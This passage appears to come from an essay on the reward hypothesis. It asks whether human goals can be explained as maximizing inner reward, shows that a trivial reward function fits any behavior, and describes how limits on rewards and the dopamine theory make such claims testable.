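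This view can explain some behavior that seems to contradict it. An athlete endures painful training because the return includes later rewards as well as present ones. The view can also explain why a person makes sacrifices to help others, if helping is itself one of the inner rewards. Intrinsic motivation fits too, since Barto treats curiosity as a primary reward. Striving play fits if people have learned that they enjoy a game more when they sincerely try to win it. The defender can also say that people adopt new goals, such as collecting parking spaces, because they expect to enjoy pursuing them.

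The view would be less plausible if people kept goals that had stopped predicting any inner reward, because a learned value should fade once the reward no longer follows, as a cue loses its effect on an animal when food stops coming. Suppose a man tends a grave for 30 years because of a promise. If researchers could show that he got no satisfaction or approval from it, and would have felt no guilt about stopping, a learned value would be a poor explanation. The view would also be less plausible if an argument alone could give people a new final goal without changing what rewards they expected.

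The defender can always answer that there was some reward that the researchers missed. In fact, a reward can be found for any behavior at all. Let h be everything that has happened to a person so far, and a an action that he or she might take next. Then define

r(h, a) = 1 if the person takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The person always gets the highest possible reward under this definition, whether he or she keeps a promise or breaks it. A reward of 0 for every action also fits any behavior, because all actions are then equally good. If the reward hypothesis means only that some reward fits a person's behavior, no observation of behavior could refute it. Sutton's wording, that goals "can be well thought of" as maximizing reward, allows this reading, though a reward that merely repeats what a person did is hardly a good way to think about his or her goals.

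The claim becomes testable when it limits what can count as a reward. One way is to rule out rewards that depend on the whole past, which means some goals can no longer be expressed as rewards. Another is to measure a person's rewards in one setting and use them to predict choices in another. Suppose a researcher studies which opponents a chess player picks and concludes that a win is worth 1 to the player and an evenly matched game is worth 2. An honest game against an equal opponent is then worth 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, while a certain win by cheating is worth 1, so the player should refuse to cheat. If the player cheats, the estimate was wrong. The researcher can explain the cheating by adding a reward for prize money, but then has to test the new estimate on choices other than those that prompted the change.

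The dopamine theory ran this kind of risk by predicting what certain neurons would do when a reward came early, came late or failed to come. Many experiments matched its predictions, which were also specific enough that the results of Burke and colleagues in mice challenged the theory. No theory of human goals as a whole makes predictions that precise, because nobody has yet produced a list of inner rewards, with their weights, that could be shown to be wrong in the same way.
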